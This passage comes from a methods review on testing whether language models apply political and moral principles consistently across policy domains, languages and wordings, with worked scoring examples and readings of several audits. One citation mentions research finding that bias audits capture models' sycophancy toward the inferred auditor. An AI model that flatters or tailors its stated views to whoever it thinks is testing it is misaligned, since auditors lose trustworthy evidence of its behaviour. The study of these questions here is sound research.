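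*Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) compared response formats using real posts by politicians. For each post, a model answered five multiple-choice questions about its stance, then wrote a reply to the politician and a comment to accompany a quotation of the post. Gemma 3 12B was tested on 2,000 posts, and at least four of its five multiple-choice answers agreed on 1,460 of them. The reply and the comment both matched that stance on only 714 of those 1,460 posts (48.9 percent). A model can therefore pass a paraphrase check within one format and still take a different stance when it writes freely.

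### Length and language

Most tests ask models for short answers, but users often want long ones. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared the values that models express in each. They asked models to choose between two actions in 1,360 everyday dilemmas and inferred from the choices which of 301 values, such as honesty or privacy, each model favoured. They also asked for 5, 10 or 20 arguments, with the most important first, and ranked the values by how early they appeared.

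The two rankings correlated only weakly. Part of the mismatch may come from the method, since choosing an action and ordering arguments are different tasks, and a model might put its best argument last despite the instructions. But the long answers also disagreed among themselves. Rankings from 10 and 20 arguments matched each other better than either matched rankings from 5. The rankings were less stable on social questions such as crime and automation than on everyday dilemmas. All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the much larger models most people use.

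The effect of language seems to depend heavily on the subject. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked models about international disputes in the languages of both sides. The models' stances reversed between languages in 36.7 percent of cases. GPT-4o-mini supported Greece's claim to the Aegean islands when asked in Greek and Turkey's when asked in Turkish.

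In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2026) found few significant differences between Western languages on ordinary policy questions. The exceptions were concentrated in particular policy areas. On average, models favoured environmental protection more in German, Spanish and Italian than in English, and three models also showed differences between languages on the environment and the welfare state. Debevc and colleagues found typical language effects of 0.5 to 0.8 points on the 20-point compass scale. Effects of that size are small compared with a reversal, but they matter if two domains differ by only a point. An investigator who tested drugs in English and loans in Spanish could not separate the effect of language from the effect of domain.

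### When a gap between domains counts

A difference between domains is evidence about principle only if it is larger than the variation within each domain. Suppose a model allows the drug in 95, 100, 90 and 95 percent of runs under four wordings, and the loan in 100, 40, 95 and 45 percent. The averages, 95 and 70, are 25 points apart, but two wordings of the loan question differ by 60. The model's answer about the drug is stable, but its answer about the loan changes with the wording. If the loan figures were instead 10, 15, 5 and 10 percent, the averages would be 85 points apart, and no two wordings of either question would differ by more than 10. The verdicts would then really differ between the two cases, and the investigator could look for a relevant difference that justifies this.

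A claim about lending in general needs many different lending cases, not just many wordings of one loan question, because cases within a domain also differ from each other. This is the main weakness of the finance and medicine comparison. Elkins and Chun had only two scenarios per domain and call the gap exploratory. Running the same four scenarios thousands more times would not help, because it would add no new cases. Even if both finance scenarios were more sensitive than both medical ones, assigning the four scenarios to the two domains at random would produce that result one time in six. Finance and medicine were also the highest and lowest of seven domains, which makes a large gap by chance even more likely.

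The labels are debatable too. The robbery dilemma counts as finance, but it is about a father who needs money for his daughter's surgery.

If a gap fails this test, the model may still be applying different principles, because noisy answers can hide a real change. When the answers are that noisy, the investigator needs more cases or has to leave the question open.

### Are larger models steadier?

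The smallest models are clearly unreliable, but among the rest, size doesn't predict reliability well. Alali and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-5 changed stance less often than GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini when the prompts varied. However, some of the prompts added an argument for one side, and a model that changes stance in response to an argument isn't necessarily unreliable. The study covered nine models and 24 issues, and the stance never changed in 118 of the 216 model-issue pairs.

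Osman and colleagues compared sizes within four families of open models, none above 14 billion parameters, and found no reliable improvement with size. Agreement across the multiple-choice questions rose with size for DeepSeek, but for Gemma it fell from 64.2 percent at 4 billion parameters to 49.9 percent at 12 billion. In Elkins and Chun's tests, the five models most sensitive to wording were the four small open models and a commercial one, Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored 0.71 (lower is steadier). GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash were the steadiest at 0.18. Reasoning before answering may matter more than size, since Grok 4.1 scored 0.20 with its reasoning mode and 0.47 without it.

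An investigator therefore has to run the checks on the model in question, and again after each update.

### What to do with items that fail

Researchers can drop unstable items and compare domains using the rest. Weeber and colleagues applied this approach to whole models. Using a filter adapted from Ceron and colleagues, they kept only the 6 of 15 models that passed at least half of the robustness tests on average, and then compared languages and policy areas. This removes a lot of noise, but a model can pass the filter and still be erratic on particular statements, so a study of principle should also filter individual items.

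Dropping items reduces coverage, and the loss is greater with matched cases because losing one case makes its partner useless. If 10 percent of medical cases and 40 percent of financial ones fail independently, only 54 percent of the pairs remain (0.9 × 0.6). The remaining pairs will also tend to be the less controversial ones, where a model is more likely to look principled, so the filter can hide the conflicts that the investigator wanted to study.

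The alternative is to keep the items that fail the checks and report the failure rate as a finding. The rate is useful because most users ask a question once and get whichever answer comes up. A model that bans the loan in half of its replies treats similar borrowers differently, whatever its principles. But the failure rate can't show which principle the model applies, and including unstable items in the main score reintroduces the error that the checks were meant to prevent.

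The test itself also causes some failures. Osman and colleagues examined 30 cases in which the methods disagreed and found three wrong labels from the AI judge. In other cases, the model lacked context, refused, or answered a side issue. Many more responses expressed only weak or qualified support or opposition. Reading a sample of failures before blaming the model can help identify these cases.

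A majority vote over several wordings records a two-to-one split as if it were unanimous, a drawback that Alali and colleagues acknowledge in their own method. Osman and colleagues handle this better by excluding posts on which the methods conflict from their analysis of stances and reporting how many they excluded. For a test of principle, the investigator should set the threshold for a stable answer before seeing any answers, score only the pairs in which both cases meet it, and publish each domain's failure rate beside the score. A reader can then see whether a model that looks consistent on lending met the threshold in forty loan cases or in four.

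## Scoring consistency: a worked example

After setting aside the unstable answers, the investigator needs a scoring key to measure how consistent the rest are. The same eight answers can be perfectly consistent under one key and as inconsistent as possible under another, as in the example below, which uses two invented models.

This example measures consistency within one individual, so it can't use Converse's constraint, which describes how opinions go together across many people. Barton and Parsons (1977) outlined how to calculate individual consistency in *Measuring Belief System Structure*. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* calculates it for both models and voters by coding each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal answer as -1, then taking the variance. This example uses the same measure.

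### Eight questions and two keys

An investigator asks two models four social questions and four economic ones, and scores each answer on two keys. On the left-right key, a left-wing answer scores +1 and a right-wing answer scores -1. Swapping the signs would not change the variance. On the liberty key, an answer scores +1 if it leaves the decision to the people involved and -1 if it lets the law override them.

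| Question | Model A | Model B | A, left-right | A, liberty | B, left-right | B, liberty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should adults be free to use cannabis? | Yes | Yes | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Should dying patients be free to get a doctor's help to end their lives? | Yes | Yes | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Should same-sex couples be free to marry? | Yes | Yes | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Should adults be free to use contraception? | Yes | Yes | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
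| Should the law set a minimum wage? | Yes | No | +1 | -1 | -1 | +1 |
| Should the law limit rents? | Yes | No | +1 | -1 | -1 | +1 |
| Should the law cap interest on loans? | Yes | No | +1 | -1 | -1 | +1 |
| Should the law make everyone buy health insurance? | Yes | No | +1 | -1 | -1 | +1 |
| **Mean** | | | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Variance** | | | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Model A takes the left-wing position on all eight questions. Model B protects individual choice on all eight.

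The variance is the average squared distance of the answers from their mean, m. Every answer x is either +1 or -1, so x² is always 1, and the formula becomes very simple:

variance = average of (x - m)² = average of x² - 2m × (average of x) + m² = 1 - 2m² + m² = 1 - m²

The variance ranges from 0, when all eight answers fall on one side and m is 1 or -1, to 1, when they split evenly and m is 0. This is the population variance, which divides by the number of answers, eight, rather than by seven as the sample variance does. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives the variance of yes-or-no data as θ(1 - θ), where θ is the share of answers on one side. The variance here is four times that, because coding the answers as +1 and -1 instead of 1 and 0 doubles the distance between them.

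An investigator who used only the left-right key would conclude that Model A is perfectly consistent and that Model B has no consistent outlook. One who used only the liberty key would conclude the opposite. A model can therefore be consistent in ideology but not in principle, or the reverse.

No model could do well on both keys here. If a model's average left-right code is s on the social questions and e on the economic ones, its left-right mean is (s + e)/2 and its liberty mean is (s - e)/2, because the two keys agree on the social questions and disagree on the economic ones. The squares of these means add up to (s² + e²)/2, which cannot exceed 1. Each variance is 1 minus the squared mean, so the two variances must add up to at least 1.

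This conflict comes from the choice of questions, and it would weaken if the investigator added social questions on which the right more often defends individual choice, such as home schooling or helmet laws. In a 2013 survey, the American polling organisation PRRI used a broader liberty key. It asked nine questions about national security, economic policy and personal liberty, and gave respondents higher scores the less government intervention they wanted. These scores had a correlation of 0.275 with left-right ideology, so the two keys measured largely different things among real respondents.

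Readers could also mistake Model B for a moderate because its left-right mean is 0. *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation* (Broockman, 2015) describes the same mistake in research on voters. A voter with one extreme liberal view and one extreme conservative view lands in the middle of an ideological scale, while a legislator with two mildly conservative views lands at the conservative end. Broockman concludes that such scales measure how often someone takes one side and show little about which policies that person wants. Codes of +1 and -1 have the same weakness, since a model that would set the minimum wage at $8 gets the same code as one that would set it at $30.

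### Counting agreement across domains

The variance also doesn't show whether a model is inconsistent between domains or within them. A third invented model, Model C, protects choice on two of the four social questions and two of the four economic ones. Its liberty variance is 1, the same as Model A's, even though Model A respects choice on social questions and overrides it on economic ones.

Counting pairs tells them apart. The investigator pairs each social question with each economic question, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 pairs, and counts the pairs in which both answers have the same code. On the liberty key, Model A agrees on 0 of 16 pairs, Model B on 16 of 16, and Model C on 8 of 16. If a model has p positive codes among the social answers and q among the economic answers, the number of agreeing pairs is:

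pq + (4 - p)(4 - q)

The first term counts the pairs in which both answers protect choice, and the second counts those in which neither does. A model that overrides choice on all eight questions therefore also scores 16 of 16. It is as consistent as Model B but applies the opposite principle, so the investigator should also report which principle the model applies.

Model C scores 8 of 16 by protecting choice on half the questions in each domain, but a model that protects choice on all four social questions and only two of the economic ones gets the same score. The average for each domain distinguishes the two models.

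In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) also count pairs. They asked three fairly small open models for three responses to each moral scenario under one ethical theory, such as utilitarianism. They translated the responses into logical statements and checked each of the three pairs for contradictions. The highest contradiction rate was 78 percent. But their pairs come from variations on a single scenario, so they measure something closer to reliability than to consistency across policy domains.

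Neither the variance nor the pair count tests other kinds of coherence, such as transitivity (preferring A to C if one prefers A to B and B to C) or monotonicity (preferring more of a good thing to less).

### A model that always says yes

Model A said yes to every question, so its answers could simply reflect a tendency to agree rather than left-wing politics. A model that always agreed would get exactly the same scores. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* found something similar in a version of Mistral Nemo before post-training. The model supported every proposal when "Support" was listed first and opposed every proposal when "Oppose" was listed first.

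The negation check should already have exposed a model that always says yes. The investigator can also reverse two questions in each domain. Such a model would then have a variance of 1 on both keys and agree on 8 of 16 pairs. A model with Model A's positions would keep its original scores.

Established questionnaires don't always have this balance. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports a hand count of the Political Compass in which agreeing is the right-wing answer to 36 statements and the left-wing answer to 20. A slight tendency to agree would therefore shift someone's score somewhat to the right, whatever their politics. Models still score well to the left on the test, which makes that result more convincing.

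### How much eight answers can prove

Suppose a model has no principle and effectively flips a coin for each answer. The chance that all eight codes are positive is (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 256. The chance that all eight are negative is the same, so the model has a 1 in 128 chance of looking perfectly consistent on a given key.

That chance is small for one model, but it grows when investigators test many. If 43 coin-flipping models took the test and the investigator scored them on both keys, there would be about an even chance that at least one looked perfectly consistent on one key or the other. Near-perfect scores are much more common. A coin-flipping model has at least seven of its eight codes on the same side 7 percent of the time.

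Treating the eight answers as independent also makes a high score look like stronger evidence of a shared principle than it is. Suppose one attitude determines all four of a model's answers on private life, and a separate attitude determines all four on markets. The two could match by luck half the time, giving the model a perfect 16 of 16 without any shared principle. More questions about rents and wages would not lower that chance, but more domains would. With six domains, the chance that all the attitudes match by luck falls to 1 in 32.

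Standard error bars can make the problem worse. Bowyer and colleagues point out that when all the answers agree, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly suggests certainty. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which still has some width when the answers are unanimous. For Model B's eight out of eight, the 95 percent Wilson interval runs from 68 to 100 percent. So even if the eight questions were a random sample, Model B might override choice in almost a third of all such questions. The investigator would need 35 unanimous answers to raise the lower end above 90 percent.

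Eight questions are enough to explain a method, but too few to support a conclusion about a real model. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) set a minimum of 15 items for a statistical package designed for small tests of AI systems.

Errors in individual answers matter too, especially in very short tests. *Less Liberty Than Meets the Eye* describes a hypothetical population of only liberals and conservatives, who answer two yes-or-no questions and get each one wrong 25 percent of the time. A pollster would classify 18.75 percent of them as libertarians, although there are none. Such misclassification is much less likely with eight questions. A model that held Model A's positions and made errors at the same rate would give Model B's exact answers in only about one in 800 tests. But errors can also hide a principle. If Model B got each question wrong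 10 percent of the time, it would get a perfect liberty score in only 43 percent of tests.

### Recoding the loan question

In the left-right key, support for a cap on loan interest counts as left-wing. That classification is no longer easy to make in the United States. Fortune (2026) reported in January that President Trump had called for a cap on credit card rates, which he had also promised in his 2024 campaign. A statement from Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley Urges Congress to Pass His Legislation to Cap Credit Card Rates* (2026), describes a bill for a five-year cap of 10 percent that Hawley, a Republican, introduced with Bernie Sanders, an independent on the left.

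An investigator could reasonably keep the original code or drop the question. Someone who thought the cap was now supported mainly by the populist right might even reverse the code. The table gives both models' left-right scores under each choice, using the same answers each time.

| Support for a loan cap counts as | Model A, variance | Model A, agreeing pairs | Model B, variance | Model B, agreeing pairs |
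|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing | 0 | 16 of 16 | 1 | 0 of 16 |
| Right-wing | 0.44 | 12 of 16 | 0.94 | 4 of 16 |
| Neither (question dropped) | 0 | 12 of 12 | 0.98 | 0 of 12 |

Reversing one code raises Model A's variance from 0 to 0.44, because its mean falls from 1 to 0.75 and 1 - 0.75² is about 0.44. The same change in a 46-question test would raise the variance to only 0.09.

A relevant difference similarly affects the liberty key. Suppose Model B had supported the cap because lenders often hide the true cost of a loan. Under the original key, that answer would score -1, Model B's liberty variance would rise to 0.44, and it would agree on 12 of 16 pairs. But the liberty rule doesn't cover loans with hidden costs. If the question leaves open whether borrowers know the cost, the investigator should drop or rewrite it, not reverse its code. Dropping it returns Model B's variance to 0,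 with agreement on 12 of 12 pairs.

The marriage question is also open to dispute. In PRRI's survey, 71 percent of those the scale classified as libertarians supported legalizing marijuana and 70 percent supported assisted dying, but 59 percent opposed same-sex marriage. Some may have made an exception to their principle. Others may have seen marriage as recognition by the state, so that withholding it does not forbid anyone from doing anything. An investigator who accepts that argument should drop the question from the liberty key.

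### What to report

Readers can check a consistency score only if they can see every question and its code on each key. The investigator should also explain who assigned the codes and how someone else checked them, because even the direction of a question is easy to get wrong. When Ibrahim and colleagues combined surveys from many countries, a rule based on the answer labels got the direction right for only 6 of 23 questions, and a method based on correlations was right 29 percent of the time. They instead coded the questions by hand, with some help from a language model they had first tested against human codes.

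If a language model classifies free-text answers, people should also code a random sample of those answers. Arawjo warns that statistical tests on a model's raw judgments can produce false findings even when the model agrees closely with human judges. Researchers can use the human codes to estimate the model's errors and correct the results for them.

A report should give the variance, the mean for each domain, the number of agreeing pairs, an interval and the number of questions. The number of questions matters because short tests make models look more consistent. A model that answers by coin flip has an average variance of 0.875 on eight questions and 0.98 on 46, so scores from tests of different lengths aren't directly comparable. The report should also include the exact model version, the date and the full prompts, since any of them could change the answers.

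The investigator can handle disputed codes with multiverse analysis, which repeats an analysis under every reasonable set of choices. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) reports one reanalysis under all 960 combinations of choices. A consistency test needs far fewer, since three disputed questions with three possible treatments each produce only 27 scores. *IPMAN* (2026) describes a related method, extreme bounds analysis, which looks for the smallest and largest estimates. Those two numbers are easy to report, but they give an unusual coding as much influence as a widely accepted one, so the investigator should also state which codes produced them.

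## Reading audits of models by policy domain

Much of the evidence on how models answer across domains comes from political audits, in which researchers ask a model dozens or hundreds of policy questions, sort them by domain and report its position in each. They designed these audits to find out which parties or voters a model resembles, so the questions aren't matched cases, but the results can suggest where to look for a change of principle. Two of the most detailed audits seem to contradict each other. One concluded that models have no consistent worldview, and the other that they are about as consistent as strong partisans.

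### Statements from seven European countries

Ceron and colleagues collected 239 statements from voting-advice questionnaires, the online tools that match voters with parties. The questionnaires covered elections between 2021 and 2023 in Germany, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and Switzerland. One statement was that facial recognition software should be allowed for video surveillance in public places. Three annotators decided which of eight policies each statement related to: environmental protection, the welfare state, a liberal society, an open foreign policy, a liberal economy, restrained public finances, restricted migration, and law and order. A statement could count towards two policies in opposite directions. For example, agreeing that the secret services should have less power to track people online supports a liberal society, while disagreeing supports law and order.

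The researchers spent most of their effort ruling out unstable answers. Each statement had six versions: the original, three paraphrases, a negation and a version with the opposite meaning. The researchers combined these with six instructions, listed the answer options in both orders, and sampled 30 answers to every prompt, for a total of more than half a million answers per model. They counted a model's stance on a statement only if the model passed every test, including reversing its answer when the statement was negated.

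The six models had between 7 and 70 billion parameters and included Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. All are now several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The two smallest gave too few reliable answers to assess on most policies. The larger models' answers favored the left-wing positions of a bigger welfare state, a liberal society and, to varying degrees, environmental protection. But answers from GPT-3.5 and the two larger Llama 2 models also favored law and order, and showed no steady leaning on migration or foreign policy. Ceron and colleagues concluded that the models had political biases but no consistent worldview.

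The surprising result, on law and order, has the weakest support. It rests on 19 statements, and the annotators agreed less about this category than about any other. Each policy's score runs from -1 to +1, with half the weight given to statements where agreeing supports the policy and half to statements where disagreeing does. Law and order has 14 statements of the first kind and only 5 of the second, so each of those 5 can move the score by 0.2.

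Agreeing was the supportive answer in 70 to 76 percent of the statements about the four policies that the larger models clearly supported, and in 34 to 50 percent of those about the other four. The equal weighting and the negation test should remove most of the effect of a simple habit of saying yes. But nearly all the models' reliable answers leaned towards agreement, so the wording of the statements may still have contributed to the result.

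Small categories are common in this kind of research. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) draws on three Swedish voting-advice questionnaires and covers 97 issues in eight domains, with 8 to 16 issues in each.

### Later results in five languages

Weeber and colleagues put the same statements to newer models in five languages. Among the six models that passed their robustness filter, law and order was the only policy on which some models took a left-wing stance and others a right-wing one. Support for law and order therefore wasn't a general trait of language models, even fairly similar ones. Models differed from each other much more than any one model differed between languages.

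They then trained two small models, Phi-3.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, to favor either left-wing or right-wing answers to statements from English-language party manifestos. The models' positions moved in the intended direction on most policies and in all five languages. The training statements covered many policy areas, so the models could have learned each position separately, and the result does not establish that changing a model's position on one policy changes its positions on others. One way to test that would be to train a model on welfare alone and check whether its answers on policing also moved.

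The lack of a steady preference on foreign policy is also easy to misread, because a category average near zero can hide firm positions on individual disputes. Alali and colleagues found that none of their five prompting techniques changed models' stances on the blockade of Qatar or the oppression of Palestinians, although other stances were easy to shift.

### Forty-six questions for American voters

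The 2026 revision of *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* uses a survey that 60,000 Americans answered around the 2022 midterm elections. The researchers queried 43 models and compared 41 of them with the respondents on 46 questions about eight issues, including healthcare, guns, abortion and the police. They measured consistency by the variance of the left-right codes, with lower variance meaning more consistent answers.

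The models' average variance was 0.60, compared with 0.61 for strong partisans and 0.79 for the median voter. These numbers are easier to interpret as shares of answers. A variance of 0.60 means that the squared mean is 0.40, so the mean is about 0.63 in one direction, and the typical model gave roughly (1 + 0.63)/2, or 82 percent, of its answers on the liberal side. The same calculation puts 81 percent of strong partisans' answers and 73 percent of the median voter's on one side. On a 46-question survey, the difference between a typical model and the median voter is only about four answers.

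The study also placed each model on a separate scale for each issue, with 0 as the average strong Democrat and 1 as the average strong Republican. Across all models and issues, about half of the positions were to the left of the average strong Democrat, and about 3 percent were to the right of the average strong Republican. The table shows six of the models.

| | Healthcare | Climate | Immigration | Abortion | Guns | Police |
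|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median voter | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o | -0.21 | -0.26 | 0.00 | -0.34 | -0.02 | -0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | -0.21 | -0.02 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Mistral Large | -0.21 | -0.26 | -0.46 | -0.34 | 0.06 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | -0.21 | -0.26 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.43 | 1.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | -0.21 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1.05 | 0.44 |
| Grok 4 | -0.21 | -0.02 | 0.50 | -0.34 | 1.05 | -0.18 |

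A score to the left of the average strong Democrat is less extreme than it sounds. Some strong Democrats sometimes give conservative answers, so a model that gives the liberal answer to every question on an issue will usually score to the left of their average. This probably happened on healthcare, since 32 of the 39 models with issue scores have identical scores on it.

On the police, the models range from -0.63 to 1.45. Eleven of the 39 are to the right of the median voter, and three are to the right of the average strong Republican. Support for the police varies a lot between models, much as support for law and order did in the European data.

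Each of these scores depends on a handful of questions, and different questions can produce a very different score. On the 2022 abortion questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.70, well to the right of the median voter. On the 2024 abortion questions, it scored -0.21, to the left of the average strong Democrat. If a model's score can change that much within one domain, a similar gap between two domains is weak evidence about whether the model applies a principle consistently.

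### The role-play prompts

The prompt told each model to "Pretend you are a U.S. voter being surveyed about your political preferences," so a model's answers may reflect how it portrays a voter rather than what it would tell a user. Ma and Powell found that GPT-4o exaggerates how strongly other people's attitudes correlate. A model with that tendency could portray a voter as more partisan than most real voters are.

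To test whether the voter role-play produced the political pattern, the study changed the instruction and measured agreement with the original answers using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for identical answers and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Among the 33 models that took a side on at least half of the questions under every instruction, average kappa was 0.77 when the prompt reworded the voter role, 0.72 when it didn't mention a role, and 0.62 when it asked the model to answer as a language model. The study concludes that the role-play doesn't produce the pattern.

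That conclusion is reasonable for the 33 models, with some allowance for error. If a model gives 82 percent liberal answers under both instructions, a kappa of 0.72 means that about 92 percent of its individual answers match. About four answers in 46 would then differ, which equals the gap between the typical model and the median voter. If the changes go in both directions, they will mostly cancel out in the variance, but they could still change the result for a single domain.

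The check is less reassuring for the models it leaves out. Gemini 2.5 Pro took a usable side on 87 percent of questions when the prompt reworded the voter role, but on only 2 percent when the prompt dropped the role. Its reported position on abortion or guns is therefore the one it takes when asked to play a voter. The study describes all its estimates as patterns that depend on the role.

### Bills, court cases and conversations

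The models looked much less partisan when the questions weren't from a survey. The same study asked them to vote on 1,221 bills as members of Congress and to decide 1,749 Supreme Court cases as judges. It scored each vote by whether it matched the usual Republican or Democratic vote. The median variance was 0.66 for bills and 0.99 for court cases, so about 79 percent of votes on bills and 55 percent of votes on cases were on one side. The real legislators and justices voted with their own side far more consistently, with variances of 0.19 and 0.30.

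The study's explanation is that the text of a bill or case rarely makes its political direction obvious. If so, the models' consistency on the survey may depend partly on recognizing which side each answer belongs to. But their scattered results on court cases don't show that they lacked principles. A judge who strictly applied one rule about liberty would side with the liberal justices in some cases and the conservative ones in others, and so would also look inconsistent on this measure.

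A simple habit, such as usually voting No, could also produce scatter in a model's positions. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) gave nine models official Swiss referendum booklets, which set out each policy with arguments from both sides, and asked them to vote. Two of the models voted No on 83 to 94 percent of the referendums, regardless of the political direction the proposal came from. The study found more generally that a model's measured leaning depended on the test used.

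Most users don't ask models for a vote. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* also replayed real political questions from ChatGPT users through five other models, and three judge models classified the replies in 883 conversations. Between 64 and 81 percent of each model's replies were neutral. The rest differed by subject. For example, Grok 4.1 Fast leaned conservative on war and surveillance but liberal on criminal justice. This could be a change of principle if Grok supported defendants' rights against the state but also supported the state's power to watch them. The labels don't show whether it did, and the judges agreed with each other only moderately (a kappa of 0.38).

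### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The two studies define consistency differently. Ceron and colleagues asked whether a model takes the same political side across policy areas, so supporting law and order counted against an otherwise left-wing model. The American study pooled all 46 answers, which can completely hide a disagreement between domains.

Suppose a model gave the conservative answer to all eight questions about the police and the liberal answer to the other 38. Its mean would be 30/46, or 0.65, and its variance would be 0.57. It would pass the American test, looking slightly more consistent than the average strong partisan despite switching sides entirely on one issue, but it would fail the European test.

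The questions also differ. The American survey covers issues that divide two parties, in a country where social and economic views are unusually closely linked. The European statements come from seven party systems, most with more than two sides. Categories with similar names cover different topics. The European law and order category includes the online powers of the secret services, while the American questions about the police include a national registry of officers under investigation for misconduct.

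Both studies tested GPT-3.5. Its answers favored law and order on the European statements, but it scored -0.52 on the American police questions, well to the left of the average strong Democrat. The studies used different prompts and may have used different versions of the model. Still, if an older-generation model also shows the contrast between the studies, newer models alone can't explain it.

The reliability filter is an unlikely explanation. Erratic answers tend to fall on both sides, so removing them should make a model look more consistent, yet the study that removed them found less consistency.

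### One principle or two

Neither study shows how many principles lie behind the answers. A model might reliably support both a bigger welfare state and stronger policing, which a left-right key would score as one left-wing and one right-wing position. Both positions could follow from one rule, that the state should protect people from serious harms they can't prevent alone, such as poverty and crime. They could also follow from two unrelated rules, that people in need should get help and that wrongdoers deserve punishment.

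The model might also have no rule beyond approving of proposals that sound useful. This is a real possibility for the European results, because all six instructions required the model to consider the statement's long-term impact on society, and five required a judgment of whether it was beneficial or harmful, or favorable or detrimental. That wording invites a judgment about consequences, so even a model with rules about rights would have had little opportunity to apply them.

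The rest of the European pattern fits the protection rule poorly. The larger models also supported a liberal society, a category that includes limiting the secret services' power to track people online. If tracking prevents attacks, the protection rule is a reason to allow it. A defender of the single-rule explanation would have to add a limit, for example that protection may not violate innocent people's privacy, and then check whether the model's answers on other issues fit that limit.

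Further cases could separate these explanations:

- A longer prison sentence that deters nobody and keeps no dangerous person off the streets. The protection rule gives no reason to support it, but the punishment rule does.
- Street lighting that prevents burglaries without helping to catch a single burglar. The protection rule supports it, and the punishment rule is silent.
- A welfare payment to a man who gambled away his savings. A rule about need supports it, while a rule about what people deserve may not.

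A model that leans the same way on every issue is no easier to interpret. GPT-4o is at or to the left of the average strong Democrat on all eight issues, so it is about as consistent as a model can be when positions are scored from left to right. It is also permissive on abortion and restrictive on guns. That could violate a liberty rule, or it could reflect a relevant difference, that guns endanger other people. People who oppose abortion would reply that abortion also harms someone else, so the investigator has to decide in advance how the rule treats that claim.

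A rule of leaving adults alone could explain why Grok 4, which looks inconsistent by comparison, is to the right of the average strong Republican on guns and to the left of the average strong Democrat on abortion. Its mostly liberal answers on healthcare and government spending are harder to explain this way, but they don't rule it out, because liberal answers don't always mean more state control. For example, one of the healthcare questions is about letting states import prescription drugs, which would give patients more choice.

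The name of a scale can mislead in the same way. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave 26 models three political questionnaires. The economic scales had correlations above 0.9. But the social axis of the Political Compass, which supposedly runs from authoritarian to libertarian, had almost no correlation (0.03) with another questionnaire's measure of authority. It had a correlation of 0.64 to 0.72, depending on the calculation, with a measure of cultural progressivism. Most of the models had similar positions, which makes the correlations less certain. Even so, a "libertarian" score on the Political Compass is poor evidence that a model follows a liberty principle, and may mostly reflect progressive views about culture.

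### When the facts are slanted

A model can also apply one principle consistently and still reach uneven verdicts because it gets the facts wrong in some domains. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, using 10,490 findings from leading economics and finance journals. They described each study's setting to 20 models and asked what effect one variable had on another.

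In 1,056 cases, supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect different answers. In a typical case, a market-oriented economist would expect a minimum wage to reduce hiring, while an intervention-oriented one would expect hiring not to fall. Four language models assigned these expectations without seeing the findings, and two economics professors each accepted more than 93 percent of a sample of the assignments.

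The published finding matched one of the two expectations in 878 cases. The models were right 70.3 percent of the time when the finding matched the interventionist expectation and 59.8 percent when it matched the market one. Seventeen of the 20 models were more accurate in the interventionist cases, and the average gap was still 9.5 points after the researchers matched the cases for difficulty.

This gap alone doesn't prove an ideological slant, because 57.7 percent of the findings were on the interventionist side. A model could reliably answer 30 percent of cases correctly and pick at random in the rest, choosing the interventionist answer 57.7 percent of the time because such findings are more common. It would then be right in 70.4 percent of the interventionist cases (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.577) and 59.6 percent of the market cases (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.423), which is almost identical to the real averages.

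The direction of the mistakes is better evidence. The imaginary model would make equal numbers of mistakes in each direction, but interventionist mistakes outnumbered market ones by 2.3 per 100 errors for commercial models and 7.3 for open ones. The models probably do slant toward intervention, but much less than a ten-point gap suggests. The slant may also be fading, since Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were slightly more accurate on the market side, and Lee and colleagues found that the newest models were generally moving in that direction.

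The accuracy gap also varied by field, at 20.2 points in healthcare, 14.7 in welfare and only 1.0 in trade, which had just 38 cases. Uneven errors like these could look like a change of principle. For example, a model might always support whatever it expects to leave poor people better off. If it overestimates the benefits of intervention in healthcare but not in trade, it might support a health subsidy and reject a tariff that would help the poor just as much.

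An investigator can largely avoid this problem by stating the policies' effects in the question, for example that each would lift 10,000 people out of poverty at the same cost to taxpayers. If the model still supports the subsidy and rejects the tariff, a mistaken belief about economics is a much less likely explanation.

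## Reading tests of fairness, liberty and harm avoidance

Political audits show which side a model takes, so they reveal its principles only indirectly. A few studies measure fairness or liberty more directly by making a model choose between that principle and something else. Most of these studies cover only one domain or change the question along with the domain, which limits what they can show about consistency.

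### Fairness in medicine

In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 208 short cases about patients with rare diseases. Each case offered two defensible options that served different values from medical ethics: respecting the patient's wishes (autonomy), helping the patient (beneficence), not harming the patient (nonmaleficence) or allocating resources fairly (justice). The cases never named these values, and the model could answer only A or B. A value's win rate is the share of cases involving that value in which the model chose the option that served it.

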